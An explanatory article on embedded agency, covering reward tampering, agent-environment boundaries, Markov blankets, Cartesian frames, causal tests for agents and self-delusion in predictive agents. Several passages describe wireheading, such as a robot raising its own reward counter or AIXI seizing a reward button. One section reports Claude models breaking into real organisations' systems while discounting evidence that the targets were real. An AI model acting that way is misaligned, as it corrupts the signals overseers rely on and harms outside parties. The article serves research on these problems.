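# How embedded AI agents tell themselves from their environment, and how sensing can be made tamper-resistant

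## What an agent has to tell apart, and why it is hard

An embedded agent is made of parts of the world it acts in. People and robots are embedded agents, and so are computer programs that act on anything outside themselves. A program's processor sits in a room, its memory is a pattern of charge on a chip, and its sensors are devices that someone can cover, move or unplug. Most theory in artificial intelligence instead describes an agent that is separate from its environment and exchanges messages with it. An embedded agent has two problems that this theoretical agent doesn't. It has to tell whether it or something outside it caused an event, and whether anything altered a message on the way. It has to do both with a memory and sensors that may themselves be faulty.

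### The loop of action, observation and reward

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a loading bay to a shelf in a warehouse. Its camera points at the shelf, a small program counts the parcels in the picture, and the robot receives one point for each parcel the program finds. The robot also keeps a log of past deliveries, which it consults before deciding what to fetch next.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores for its behaviour, describes such a robot with a simple loop. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets out the loop in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward,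 together with the new state, and picks again. The rule the agent uses to pick actions is its policy, and the aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this loop mathematically, using a set of states, a set of actions, a set of rewards, and a function p(s′, r | s, a) that gives the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state, so it has to keep estimating the state. The delivery robot calls for a POMDP because it receives only pictures of the shelf. A percept is the observation and reward that the agent receives at one step. A channel is any path by which information reaches or leaves the agent.

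Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. If so, the designer uses the reward to tell the agent what to achieve, and any error in the reward is also an error in the goal.

The textbook describes a similar robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. It earns one point for each can it gets and loses three whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The delivery robot instead earns its point when a program finds a parcel in a picture, which is not quite the same as a parcel being on the shelf.

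### What the loop takes for granted

In the loop, the channels are fixed. The agent has a list of actions, and choosing one is the same as performing it. Observations come in by a route that nothing else uses.

The reward is also outside the agent's control. Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment, so the boundary is usually closer to the agent than the surface of its body. A robot's motors and sensing hardware belong to the environment. So does the calculation of the reward, even when it happens inside the robot, because that calculation defines the task. The robot may know exactly how the reward is calculated, but the boundary depends only on what it can control. The boundary also has no single correct position. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, muscle twitches, or decisions about where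 to go, and the designer sets the boundary by choosing one of these descriptions.

This works well for setting up a learning problem. But assuming in a model that the agent cannot alter the reward calculation does not prevent it from doing so on real hardware. The robot is supposed to influence its reward by delivering parcels. If it can also raise the count without delivering any, the loop in both cases registers only an action followed by a reward.

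The third assumption, which mostly goes unstated, is that the world can change what the agent receives but not the agent itself. Only learning can change the agent's policy, and it follows a rule the designer chose. A designer can add a state called "broken", much as the can-collecting robot has a penalty for a flat battery, but the model still has no event in which the world replaces the agent's policy with another one.

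A POMDP can handle sensor errors of a known kind and rate, but it can handle a change in the sensor itself only if the designer anticipated that change and included it in the model. Suppose the shelf is equally likely to hold a parcel or to be empty, and the camera is right 95% of the time in either case. One report of a parcel raises the robot's estimate from 50% to 95%, and a second raises it to about 99.7% if the errors are independent. Now suppose somebody has taped a photograph of a parcel over the lens. The camera reports a parcel whatever is on the shelf, so its reports carry no information and the right estimate is still 50%. A robot whose model leaves out this possibility still calculates about 99.7% after two reports, and each further report makes it more confident.

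### Agents inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) drops these assumptions and examines how much of the theory of rational choice survives. It is an informal survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. The paper compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She has no screen or controller, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that world.

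Agents like Alexei are called dualist or Cartesian agents, after Descartes's division between mind and matter. The purest example is AIXI, a mathematical model by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. It gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so simpler worlds count for more. It drops the programs that don't match its experience so far and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over those that remain. Under some assumptions, this method does reasonably well in any environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer could run AIXI itself, so none of the computable worlds it considers can contain it.

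A dualist agent can still tamper with its reward. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, programmers push a reward button whenever they approve of AIXI's behaviour. The button is in the environment, so AIXI can evaluate plans for seizing it, and seizing it brings more reward than working out what the programmers want. This is usually called wireheading. But AIXI has no way to represent a change to itself, such as a rewrite of its own reasoning or a fault in the machine that runs it.

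On their account, an embedded agent differs from this in four ways that overlap a good deal. It has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

Each of these makes it harder to tell the agent from the world, though the effect of size is perhaps the least obvious. An embedded agent cannot hold an exact model of the world, because the model would have to include the agent, and a complete model of the agent would be as big as the agent. With an exact model, it might detect tampering by comparing what it receives with what it should receive. But its models are only approximate, so when the delivery robot gets a picture it did not expect, the camera may be at fault, or the robot's model of the warehouse may be poor.

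A large enough environment may also contain a second agent running the same program, which makes it unclear which outputs are the agent's own. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might think it controls both copies or only one, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself. Two identical robots in a warehouse face a more everyday version of this problem. If a parcel turns up on the shelf where a robot's program would have put it, the robot has to work out whether it or the other robot put it there.

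Because an embedded agent is made of parts, those parts can change and can work against each other. One of the paper's examples is an agent with one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the acting subsystem becomes much more capable than the belief-forming one, it may start to fool it. The paper concedes that agents with such neatly separate subsystems are not very realistic, but the example shows that a corrupted channel can be entirely inside the agent.

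Much of this is easier from outside, where a designer can walk up to the shelf and count the parcels. Demski and Garrabrant similarly observe that anyone who writes down a decision problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which is most of the work. The robot has to make that division from inside the world. A designer who stops visiting the warehouse and reads the robot's reports instead loses much of the advantage of being outside, because the designer then depends on the same camera as the robot.

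Embedded agency is a research agenda that nobody has fully formalised, according to *Embedded Agency*, an entry by Pace and Noosphere89 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

### What can go wrong in the warehouse

The intended reward is the score the designer means to give, here one point for each parcel on the shelf. The observed reward is the number the robot receives, one point for each parcel that the program finds in the picture. The two agree as long as the camera and the program work and nobody interferes. A mismatch can arise at several points, and the robot can also be mistaken about its own actions and past. In each case, the cause may be the robot itself, an outsider or an accident.

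| | The robot | An outsider | An accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions** | Its own arm blocks the camera, and it concludes that the lights have failed | Someone sends commands to its motors by radio | The gripper slips after the program has recorded a parcel as placed |
| **Log** | It enters a delivery that it only planned | A thief adds a false delivery to hide a missing parcel | A power cut wipes out the last hour |
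| **Reward counter** | It finds that it can write to the counter, and raises the number | An intruder resets the counter | One bit flips in memory, and a 3 becomes a 7 |
| **Camera** | It turns the camera towards a fuller shelf | Someone tapes a photograph over the lens | Glare hides a parcel |

Changing the counter and misleading the camera both raise the score without a delivery. Researchers treat them as separate problems because changing the counter interferes with the function that computes the reward, while misleading the camera interferes with the information that function receives.

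The robot may be unable to tell entries in the same row apart, because the counter shows the same 7 whatever put it there. The cause still matters, because each defence works against only some causes. A second camera protects well against glare, which seldom hides the same parcel from two angles. It protects much less well against a person who holds a photograph in front of each camera, and even less against a robot that gains from fooling the first camera, since that robot also gains from fooling the second. A locked housing keeps the thief away from the lens but doesn't stop a robot that can steer the camera from inside. A robot with no interest in cheating is still exposed to the thief and to accidental faults, such as Demski and Garrabrant's example of a cosmic ray that damages an agent's circuits so that it turns right where it nearly always turns left.

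The robot can tamper with its sensing without malice. A learning rule that strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward will strengthen an accidental swing of the camera towards a full shelf just as it strengthens a delivery.

Causes also combine. An outsider who plants a false entry in the log may get the robot to do the rest, and an accident may give an agent access that it then uses. Something like the second case happened with several AI systems in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models then met considerable evidence that their surroundings were real, and tended to discount it or explain it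 away. Anthropic later showed the evidence from one incident, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model involved, Claude Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, while the original model had clearly recognised about 1% as real during the incident. The comparison is imperfect because the copies were asked directly about something the original often didn't address, but in 72% of cases the original had attributed the evidence to the simulation. In July, Anthropic had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures by models that believed they were in an exercise. It now attributes them partly to biased reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model separately and also found that its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

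## Defining where an agent ends and its environment begins

Sutton and Barto's rule draws the boundary according to what the agent can change, so only someone who already knows what the agent is can apply it. Several formal definitions are meant to go further, using statistics, tables of options, causal experiments or the theory of computation. They differ on whether the delivery robot's camera is inside the robot.

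### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 as an aid to calculating with probabilities. Suppose a cat can trip a motion detector, and the detector can set off an alarm. The detector registers motion 80% of the time when the cat is around and 10% of the time when it isn't. The alarm sounds for 90% of detected motions and never otherwise. The chance of an alarm is then 72% with the cat around and 9% without it. But for someone who already knows that the detector registered motion, the chance is 90% either way, and news of the cat adds nothing. In symbols:

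p(cat, alarm | motion) = p(cat | motion) × p(alarm | motion)

In a network without loops, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group is included because, once an effect is observed, learning about one of its causes can change how likely the others are. If a power surge can also set off the alarm, someone who hears the alarm and learns of a surge has less reason to believe that anything moved.

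The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues turned this tool into a boundary for living things. It is part of their free energy principle, which holds that organisms survive by keeping down a quantity that limits how surprising their observations can be. They divide a system into external variables ψ, internal variables λ, and a blanket between them made of sensory variables s and active variables a. The blanket condition is:

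p(ψ, λ | s, a) = p(ψ | s, a) × p(λ | s, a)

For the delivery robot, ψ is the shelf, λ is the program's memory, s is the camera's picture and a is the motor settings. The picture is therefore part of the boundary, neither internal nor external. If the condition holds, the memory contains no information about the shelf beyond what is in the current picture and motor settings, so the robot could not use its memory to discover a photograph taped over the lens.

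*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022), the source of the burglar-alarm example with the cat, objects to treating a modelling tool as a physical boundary. It calls the original notion a Pearl blanket and the new one a Friston blanket. A Pearl blanket depends on which variables the modeller includes. In the paper's example, a neighbour with tinnitus phones when he hears the alarm or thinks he does, so the blanket of his phone call is the alarm and the tinnitus. Adding the phone's battery to the model would change the blanket, and nobody would mistake these variables for an organism's physical boundary. The paper argues that treating a blanket as the physical edge of an agent requires additional philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics does not supply.

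Their article went online in October 2021 and drew several replies. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same construct in two mathematical settings, static inference and random processes over time. It adds that one can use the free energy principle as a modelling tool without taking blankets to be physical things. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction and the danger of confusing the two readings, but see a continuum between them. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that the blanket depends on the observer, because an agent needs a causal model of its own boundary to work out what its actions did. This reply bears most directly on the robot, because on its account the robot has to represent its own boundary.

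Friston's papers define the blanket in two ways. One definition requires that external and internal variables affect each other only through the blanket. The other is the probability condition above. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) prove by counterexample that neither definition implies the other.

The robot's log illustrates informally how a system can meet the influence definition but fail the probability condition. Suppose the shelf seldom changes, and the robot noted this morning that it saw a parcel there. The shelf affected that note only through the camera, as the influence definition requires. But the note and this afternoon's picture together support a higher estimate that the shelf is full than the picture does alone, because two independent reports are better evidence than one. The memory therefore holds information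 about the shelf that the current picture lacks, so the probability condition fails. A robot that remembers anything useful about a stable world will tend to violate this condition, at least if the blanket contains only the current picture.

Biehl and colleagues also show that an extra condition in one later version of the theory turns the four groups of variables into a chain. The sensory variables then don't directly affect the internal ones, and the active variables don't directly affect the external ones. In the robot, the picture could reach the memory only through the motors, which makes it odd to call the picture sensory. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of the observations are correct but that none of them undermines the principle. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the general ideas can be saved.

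Loops are a further difficulty. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) points out that the free energy principle's intuitions about blankets came from networks without loops, where a simple rule identifies a blanket. The robot and its parcels form a loop, since the picture affects the motors, the motors move parcels, and the parcels change the picture.

*One person's modus ponens* (2022) defends the use of blankets by citing work on systems with many variables, where the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the system grows. That work uses "soft" blankets, which may leak, and an index that is zero for a perfect seal. The result supports the claim that blankets exist, but it is little help in finding agents, because if nearly every large system contains soft blankets, a warehouse will have plenty of them around things that are not agents.

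### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant, one of the two authors of *Embedded Agency*, accepts that the boundary depends on how someone describes the world, and builds the description into the mathematics. In Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a frame over a set of possible worlds W is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of the environment's options, and the operation · takes one of each and returns a world. A small frame is simply a table. Here the agent takes an umbrella or doesn't, and the environment supplies rain or sun:

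| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | ur | us |
| **No umbrella** | nr | ns |

A property of the world is a set of worlds, such as {ur, us} for "the agent has an umbrella". The agent can ensure a property if some row lies entirely inside it, and can prevent a property if some row lies entirely outside it. It controls a property if it can do both. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can ensure that it stays dry, {ur, us, ns}, by taking the umbrella, but it cannot prevent itself from staying dry, because it cannot make it rain.

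An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that acts like the first when the property is true and like the second when it is false. The agent in the table does not observe the rain, because it has no row for "umbrella if and only if it rains". If it can look out of the window first, the table gains that row and a fourth, "umbrella if and only if it is sunny". The agent now observes whether it is raining and controls whether its umbrella matches the weather.

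The same four worlds allow other divisions. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first post in Garrabrant's sequence, considers a powerless bystander, for whom the environment settles both the weather and the umbrella:

| | ur | us | nr | ns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only option** | ur | us | nr | ns |

The bystander controls nothing, but it observes everything because, with only one option, it trivially has every conditional policy. If the agent instead chooses the weather as well as the umbrella, the table becomes a single column of four rows. That agent controls every property that is neither certain nor impossible, and observes none of them.

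This is an instance of a general theorem that no agent can observe a property it controls, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose an agent could both control and observe whether it has an umbrella. It would then have the option "take an umbrella if and only if I have no umbrella", which is impossible. More generally, if a property is observable, every column of the table must lie entirely inside or entirely outside it.

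The delivery robot can cover its lens or leave it alone, and the shelf can be full or empty. The picture shows a parcel only when the shelf is full and the lens is clear. When the shelf is full, the robot's choice decides whether the picture shows a parcel, so the robot cannot observe this in Garrabrant's sense, even though the picture is in its memory. It might be able to if the camera were fixed and out of its reach. A picture therefore works as an input only to the extent that the robot's choices cannot alter it.

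Whether the camera is part of the agent or its environment depends on the table. The camera's angle belongs to the rows if the robot chooses it and to the columns if somebody else does. The frame separates some causes of tampering, since a robot covering its own lens is a change of row, while a thief fooling the camera with a photograph is a change of column. But glare is also a change of column, so the frame doesn't distinguish the thief from an accident.

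A frame can also include worlds in which the agent never exists. Garrabrant adds a column that has the same world in every row, one where a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Any property the agent can ensure must then hold in the meteor world, and any property it can prevent must fail there. No property can do both, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure that, if no meteor strikes, it carries an umbrella. An embedded robot is in a similar position, since someone may scrap it before it is first used.

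The drawback of this flexibility is that the framework assumes the agent's freedom to choose. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a shorter presentation for philosophers, call it the framework's most fundamental building block. Swapping rows and columns gives an equally valid frame in which the weather is the agent, choosing whether to rain, and the person and umbrella are part of the environment. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends the tables to many agents, but it also requires the agents and their options to be specified first.

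The level of detail in W also matters, because Garrabrant and colleagues treat two options as the same if they lead to the same worlds. If W records only what is on the shelf, covering the lens and leaving it alone count as the same option, so the model cannot represent the tampering.

### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had other consequences. This distinguishes a person from the weather. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly reduces the flow as well as any designed plug, but it is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

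Their main example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and the mouse scores one point (U) for reaching it. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left gets it 30% of the time.

The test distinguishes a variable's value from its mechanism, the rule that produces the value. The mechanism is how slippery the ice is for X, how likely the cheese is to be on each side for U, and the mouse's decision rule for D.

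1. Hold every variable and mechanism fixed except two. Vary one of the two, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Look at the arrows between mechanisms. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left 90% of the time, over enough trials for the mouse to notice, going left becomes the better choice and the mouse's rule changes. So there is an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. Changing the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way produces another.
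3. Find out what the mouse is after. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. The score has nothing further downstream to cut, so the mouse goes on adapting to the cheese mechanism.
4. Check that the adaptation has a purpose. If the choice no longer affects the position, the mouse should stop adapting to the cheese as well.
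5. Label as a decision any variable whose rule passes both checks, and label as a goal the variable it responds to. Decisions and goals that these arrows connect belong to the same agent.

An ordinary camera fails the test because it forms pictures in the same way whatever happens as a result, so it belongs to the environment. Camera software trained to choose whatever angle raised the parcel count would pass. Step 5 would assign this software and the robot's arm to one agent because both are optimized for the same score, so aiming the camera would count as part of the robot.

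The test could also help address tampering. If the robot adapts to changes in how the program counts parcels, but ignores where the parcels end up once the count no longer depends on them, then its goal is the count, and the parcels are a means to it. The test can in principle distinguish interference by an outsider from an accident, which a Cartesian frame cannot do. A thief would change methods if photographs stopped working, whereas glare would keep falling in the same place.

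The definition has some surprising consequences. A thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, a policy that has stopped learning is generally not an agent, while the training process that produced it is. A delivery robot with a frozen program would therefore be an agent only in combination with its training, which may have taken place in another building. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight about where simple agents get their goals, but the definition does not help a robot that has to find its own boundary while it is working.

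The test is guaranteed to give correct answers only under strong assumptions. Agents must always choose the best available response, and experimenters must be able to set any mechanism to any deterministic rule and make the agents aware of it. Agents must also have separate goals. When a human and a robot assistant share one score, the procedure merges them into a single agent, and it would presumably do the same to two warehouse robots scored on a shared parcel count.

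The result also depends on the choice of variables. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common kind of learning program in which one part, the critic, predicts rewards and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model contains two agents, because the critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor for high ones, while a coarser model of the same program contains one. If the modeller leaves out a real decision, the variables it directly affects are labelled as decisions instead. For example, if a model of the warehouse left out the robot's program, the camera angle could look like the decision.

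*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the related point that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, and that the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables. In the mouse example, the test detects an agent in one version but not in the other. The 2024 paper therefore builds its own measure on ordinary causal models, and adds that the earlier algorithm is theoretical and impractical to apply. That criticism seems a little harsh for software simulations, where Kenton and colleagues expect experiments to need few resources, but it is fair for a robot in a working warehouse.

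### Space-time embedded intelligence

All of these definitions start from a list of variables or options somebody has drawn up. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) instead starts from the universe as a single computation and treats the agent as some of its data. As Orseau explained in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), any program people write will run inside the world, so the world computes the agent.

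They do this in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are in the environment, but a separate machine still runs the code. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy the agent will actually have, which may be different. The environment can therefore replace the agent's policy, an event that a Markov decision process lacks. This also means that no learner can be universally best, because for any given agent there is an environment that recognises its code and always gives it no reward, while giving every other agent the full reward.

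In the second stage the separate machine disappears, and the environment computes the agent too. Actions and observations drop out of the mathematics, leaving a sequence of states of the agent, π₁, π₂ and so on. The value of a history is:

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) × [γ_t u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)]

The sum runs over every possible next state π_t. ρ is the probability that the universe produces that state after the earlier states, π_<t. The function u scores the history through step t, and γ_t is the weight of that step. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs within a fixed length in bits. That limit represents how much code the programmers are willing to write.

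In one example, Orseau and Ring use a grid of cells that update by fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and u is 1 while the heart is intact. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. If two steps are weighted equally and one initial program's heart has a 90% chance of surviving each step, that program's value is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.81 = 0.855. A program that dodges gliders and has a 99% chance of surviving each step has a value of about 0.985. The second program ranks higher even though the equation has no term for sensing, dodging or a boundary between agent and environment.

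Orseau and Ring also describe the universe as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agent occupies one tape, which the machine uses like any other working memory. Once the computation starts, they write, the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear". After that, π_t is best understood as whatever part of the universe the scoring function evaluates, which can be the whole universe.

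The delivery robot's camera is then more data on the tapes. It is part of the robot only if the window includes it, and whoever writes down u and ρ chooses the window. The robot covering its lens, a thief taping a photograph over it and glare on the glass are all steps of one computation, and the equation does not distinguish between them. The robot's decisions are also computations that the universe performs, so on this account only the processes that wrote its initial program exercised genuine choice, and those processes are part of the universe too.

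Orseau and Ring admit that hiding the interaction loop makes an agent's actions harder to reason about, and that we know very little about ρ. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that the framework cannot be the basis of a solution, because it assumes nothing about how an agent observes its surroundings and so provides no way to calculate ρ. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. This objection is persuasive for the robot, which has to decide whether to believe a picture, because the model doesn't represent pictures. Wyeth and Hutter prefer to change AIXI as little as possible, keeping actions and percepts as separate items but letting the agent predict both with the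 same rules.

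## Agents that must predict their own actions

An agent that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else can come to treat those actions as evidence about the world. This is sometimes right, because a robot can learn something about its own program by observing its actions. But the inference can also be badly wrong. The simplest case is a program that has learned by watching people who know more than it does.

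### Mistaking a choice for a clue

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. Experts know which box holds the prize and always open it. A predictor watches many experts and learns how their choices correlate with what they find, but it never sees what they knew beforehand.

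The predictor predicts well when it only watches. It cannot foresee which box the next expert will open, so it gives each a probability of 50%. Once the expert opens the left box, the predictor correctly infers that the prize is on the left.

Then the predictor has to choose for itself. It still gives each box 50%, so it picks left at random. If it updates on its own choice as it would on an expert's, Bayes' rule gives:

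P(prize left | opens left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

It would have been just as certain about the other box if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The 1 and the 0 in the calculation are the chances that an expert opens the left box when the prize is on the left and when it is on the right. They don't apply to a predictor that chose at random.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, an event that comes from outside the model and so carries no information about its usual causes. The standard notation for this is do(·). The chance of picking left is then the same wherever the prize is, and it cancels out:

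P(prize left | do(opens left)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The predictor can still learn by looking in the box. It may draw conclusions from the effects of its action, but not from the fact that it acted.

Feedback does not always correct the error. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which machine is best picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a program imitating this expert picks machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best, so it should count against machine 3. But an expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it is the best. A program that counts its own pick as evidence therefore doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, each time it plays machine 3 and loses.

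Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three programs that conditioned on their own picks settled mostly on a wrong machine. One of them chose the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times. The programs that treated their picks as interventions tried more machines early on, and in the last five rounds they chose the best machine 14 times out of 15. These six short runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic behind them applies generally.

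The same problem can arise in language models, which learn to predict the next word of text that people wrote. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably seen the menu, so the sentence is evidence that they are. If a model produces that sentence by chance, a plain next-word predictor still continues as if it were evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps going back to cheeseburgers however often the customer says tacos. They expect the effect to be small when the conversation makes clear what the writer knew, and large when it doesn't. Retraining a model on its own text would reinforce these delusions.

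### What the remedy costs

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is a training method they call counterfactual teaching. The program chooses an action, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done at that point. The program's score depends on the probability it gave to the expert's choice, but its own choice stays in the history it must continue from. A program trained this way learns to imitate the expert while treating its own past actions as interventions.

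This requires an expert who is available throughout and can show the program what to do after it makes a mistake. Recordings of experts are not enough. If the recorded expert opened the right box and the program opens the left one, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Another recording in which an expert opened the left box doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else that time. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

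The designer also needs to know what causes what. If someone placed the prize only after the choice, and always in the chosen box, the predictor would be right to be certain. The program also has to track which symbols it produced, because a symbol it chose has different implications from the same symbol received from outside. Three binary symbols have 8 possible histories, or 64 if each symbol is also marked with its origin. A language model would have to distinguish its own words from the user's, and whether trained models can do that is a separate, empirical question.

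None of this is necessary when the program can see everything the expert saw. Conditioning and intervening then give the same answer, because the expert's action adds no information that the program lacks.

### AIXI and its view from outside

Control theory and reinforcement learning ordinarily avoid self-delusion by leaving the agent out of the model. The action is a setting that the agent chooses, and the model only has to predict what follows. AIXI, the idealised agent that weighs every computable environment, takes this approach to its limit. At step t it chooses:

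a_t = arg max_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(e_1:m ‖ a_1:m)

ξ(e_1:m ‖ a_1:m) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over programs p that turn the actions a_1:m into the percepts e_1:m

Here e is a percept, r is the reward it contains, and m is the last step. The first line gives the action that starts the best plan. It is calculated by averaging over all the percepts that might arrive, on the assumption that AIXI will pick the best action at each later step. The second line gives the probabilities by adding up program weights, where ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits.

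Suppose only two programs still fit AIXI's history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. If going left earns one point in the world the shorter program describes and nothing in the other, going left has an expected value of 0.8 points. The 80% can change only after the next percept arrives, not when AIXI chooses to go left.

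The double bar in the formula makes AIXI dualist. Actions go into the programs as input, and the programs don't have to model where those actions came from. Every action is therefore an intervention, and AIXI cannot make the mistake with the boxes. It also cannot consider that something in the world might determine its actions. Hutter nevertheless described AIXI in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) as the gold standard for practical general-purpose programs to aim at.

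### Joint AIXI

The obvious way to put such an agent into its own world is to make each hypothesis predict the actions as well. Hutter raised the idea in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and Wyeth and Hutter work it out under the name joint AIXI. Unlike space-time embedded intelligence, which has no separate actions or percepts, joint AIXI treats its history as one sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, and each hypothesis ν_i assigns a probability to the whole of it. When the agent acts, the weight of a hypothesis becomes:

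new weight of ν_i = w_i × ν_i(history, a_t) / ξ_U(history, a_t)

Hypothesis i starts with weight w_i, and ξ_U is the weighted sum over all hypotheses. A hypothesis that predicted the action well gains weight before any percept arrives.

Suppose the delivery robot from the warehouse has two equally likely hypotheses. Under one, it turns left 90% of the time and the parcels are on the left. Under the other, it turns left 10% of the time and the parcels are on the right. If it turns left, its probability that the parcels are on the left rises from 50% to 90%. Whether this update is sensible depends on why the hypotheses link the robot's turning to the parcels' location. This approach is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news for the agent to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory treats actions as interventions and recommends the one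 with the best effects.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's method of prediction can fail even in a very simple environment. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and the environment returns the same digit as its reward. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint mixture gives to the whole history of correct rewards shrinks towards zero. The probability it gives to the correct next reward repeatedly falls short of 1 by at least some fixed margin. AIXI's own mixture avoids this failure because it includes a program that copies the action, so the probability it gives to the whole history of correct rewards never falls below that program's weight.

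Part of the problem is that the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than 1, because some programs run forever without producing another symbol. Normalisation corrects this by dividing each probability by the total. If the mixture gives 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.1 to a reward of 0, the normalised values are about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with normalisation, the mixture eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

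The failure theorem assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and no computer could generate the sequence that defeats the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about what it will do. But joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so the theorem doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail. Nobody knows whether it would behave well in reasonable environments.

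They also mention a compromise, in which each hypothesis still predicts both actions and percepts but is reweighted only by how well it predicts percepts. This mixture gives the observed percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, so the copying environment cannot defeat it. In effect, it applies the remedy for self-delusion to a model that includes the agent.

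### Making self-prediction consistent

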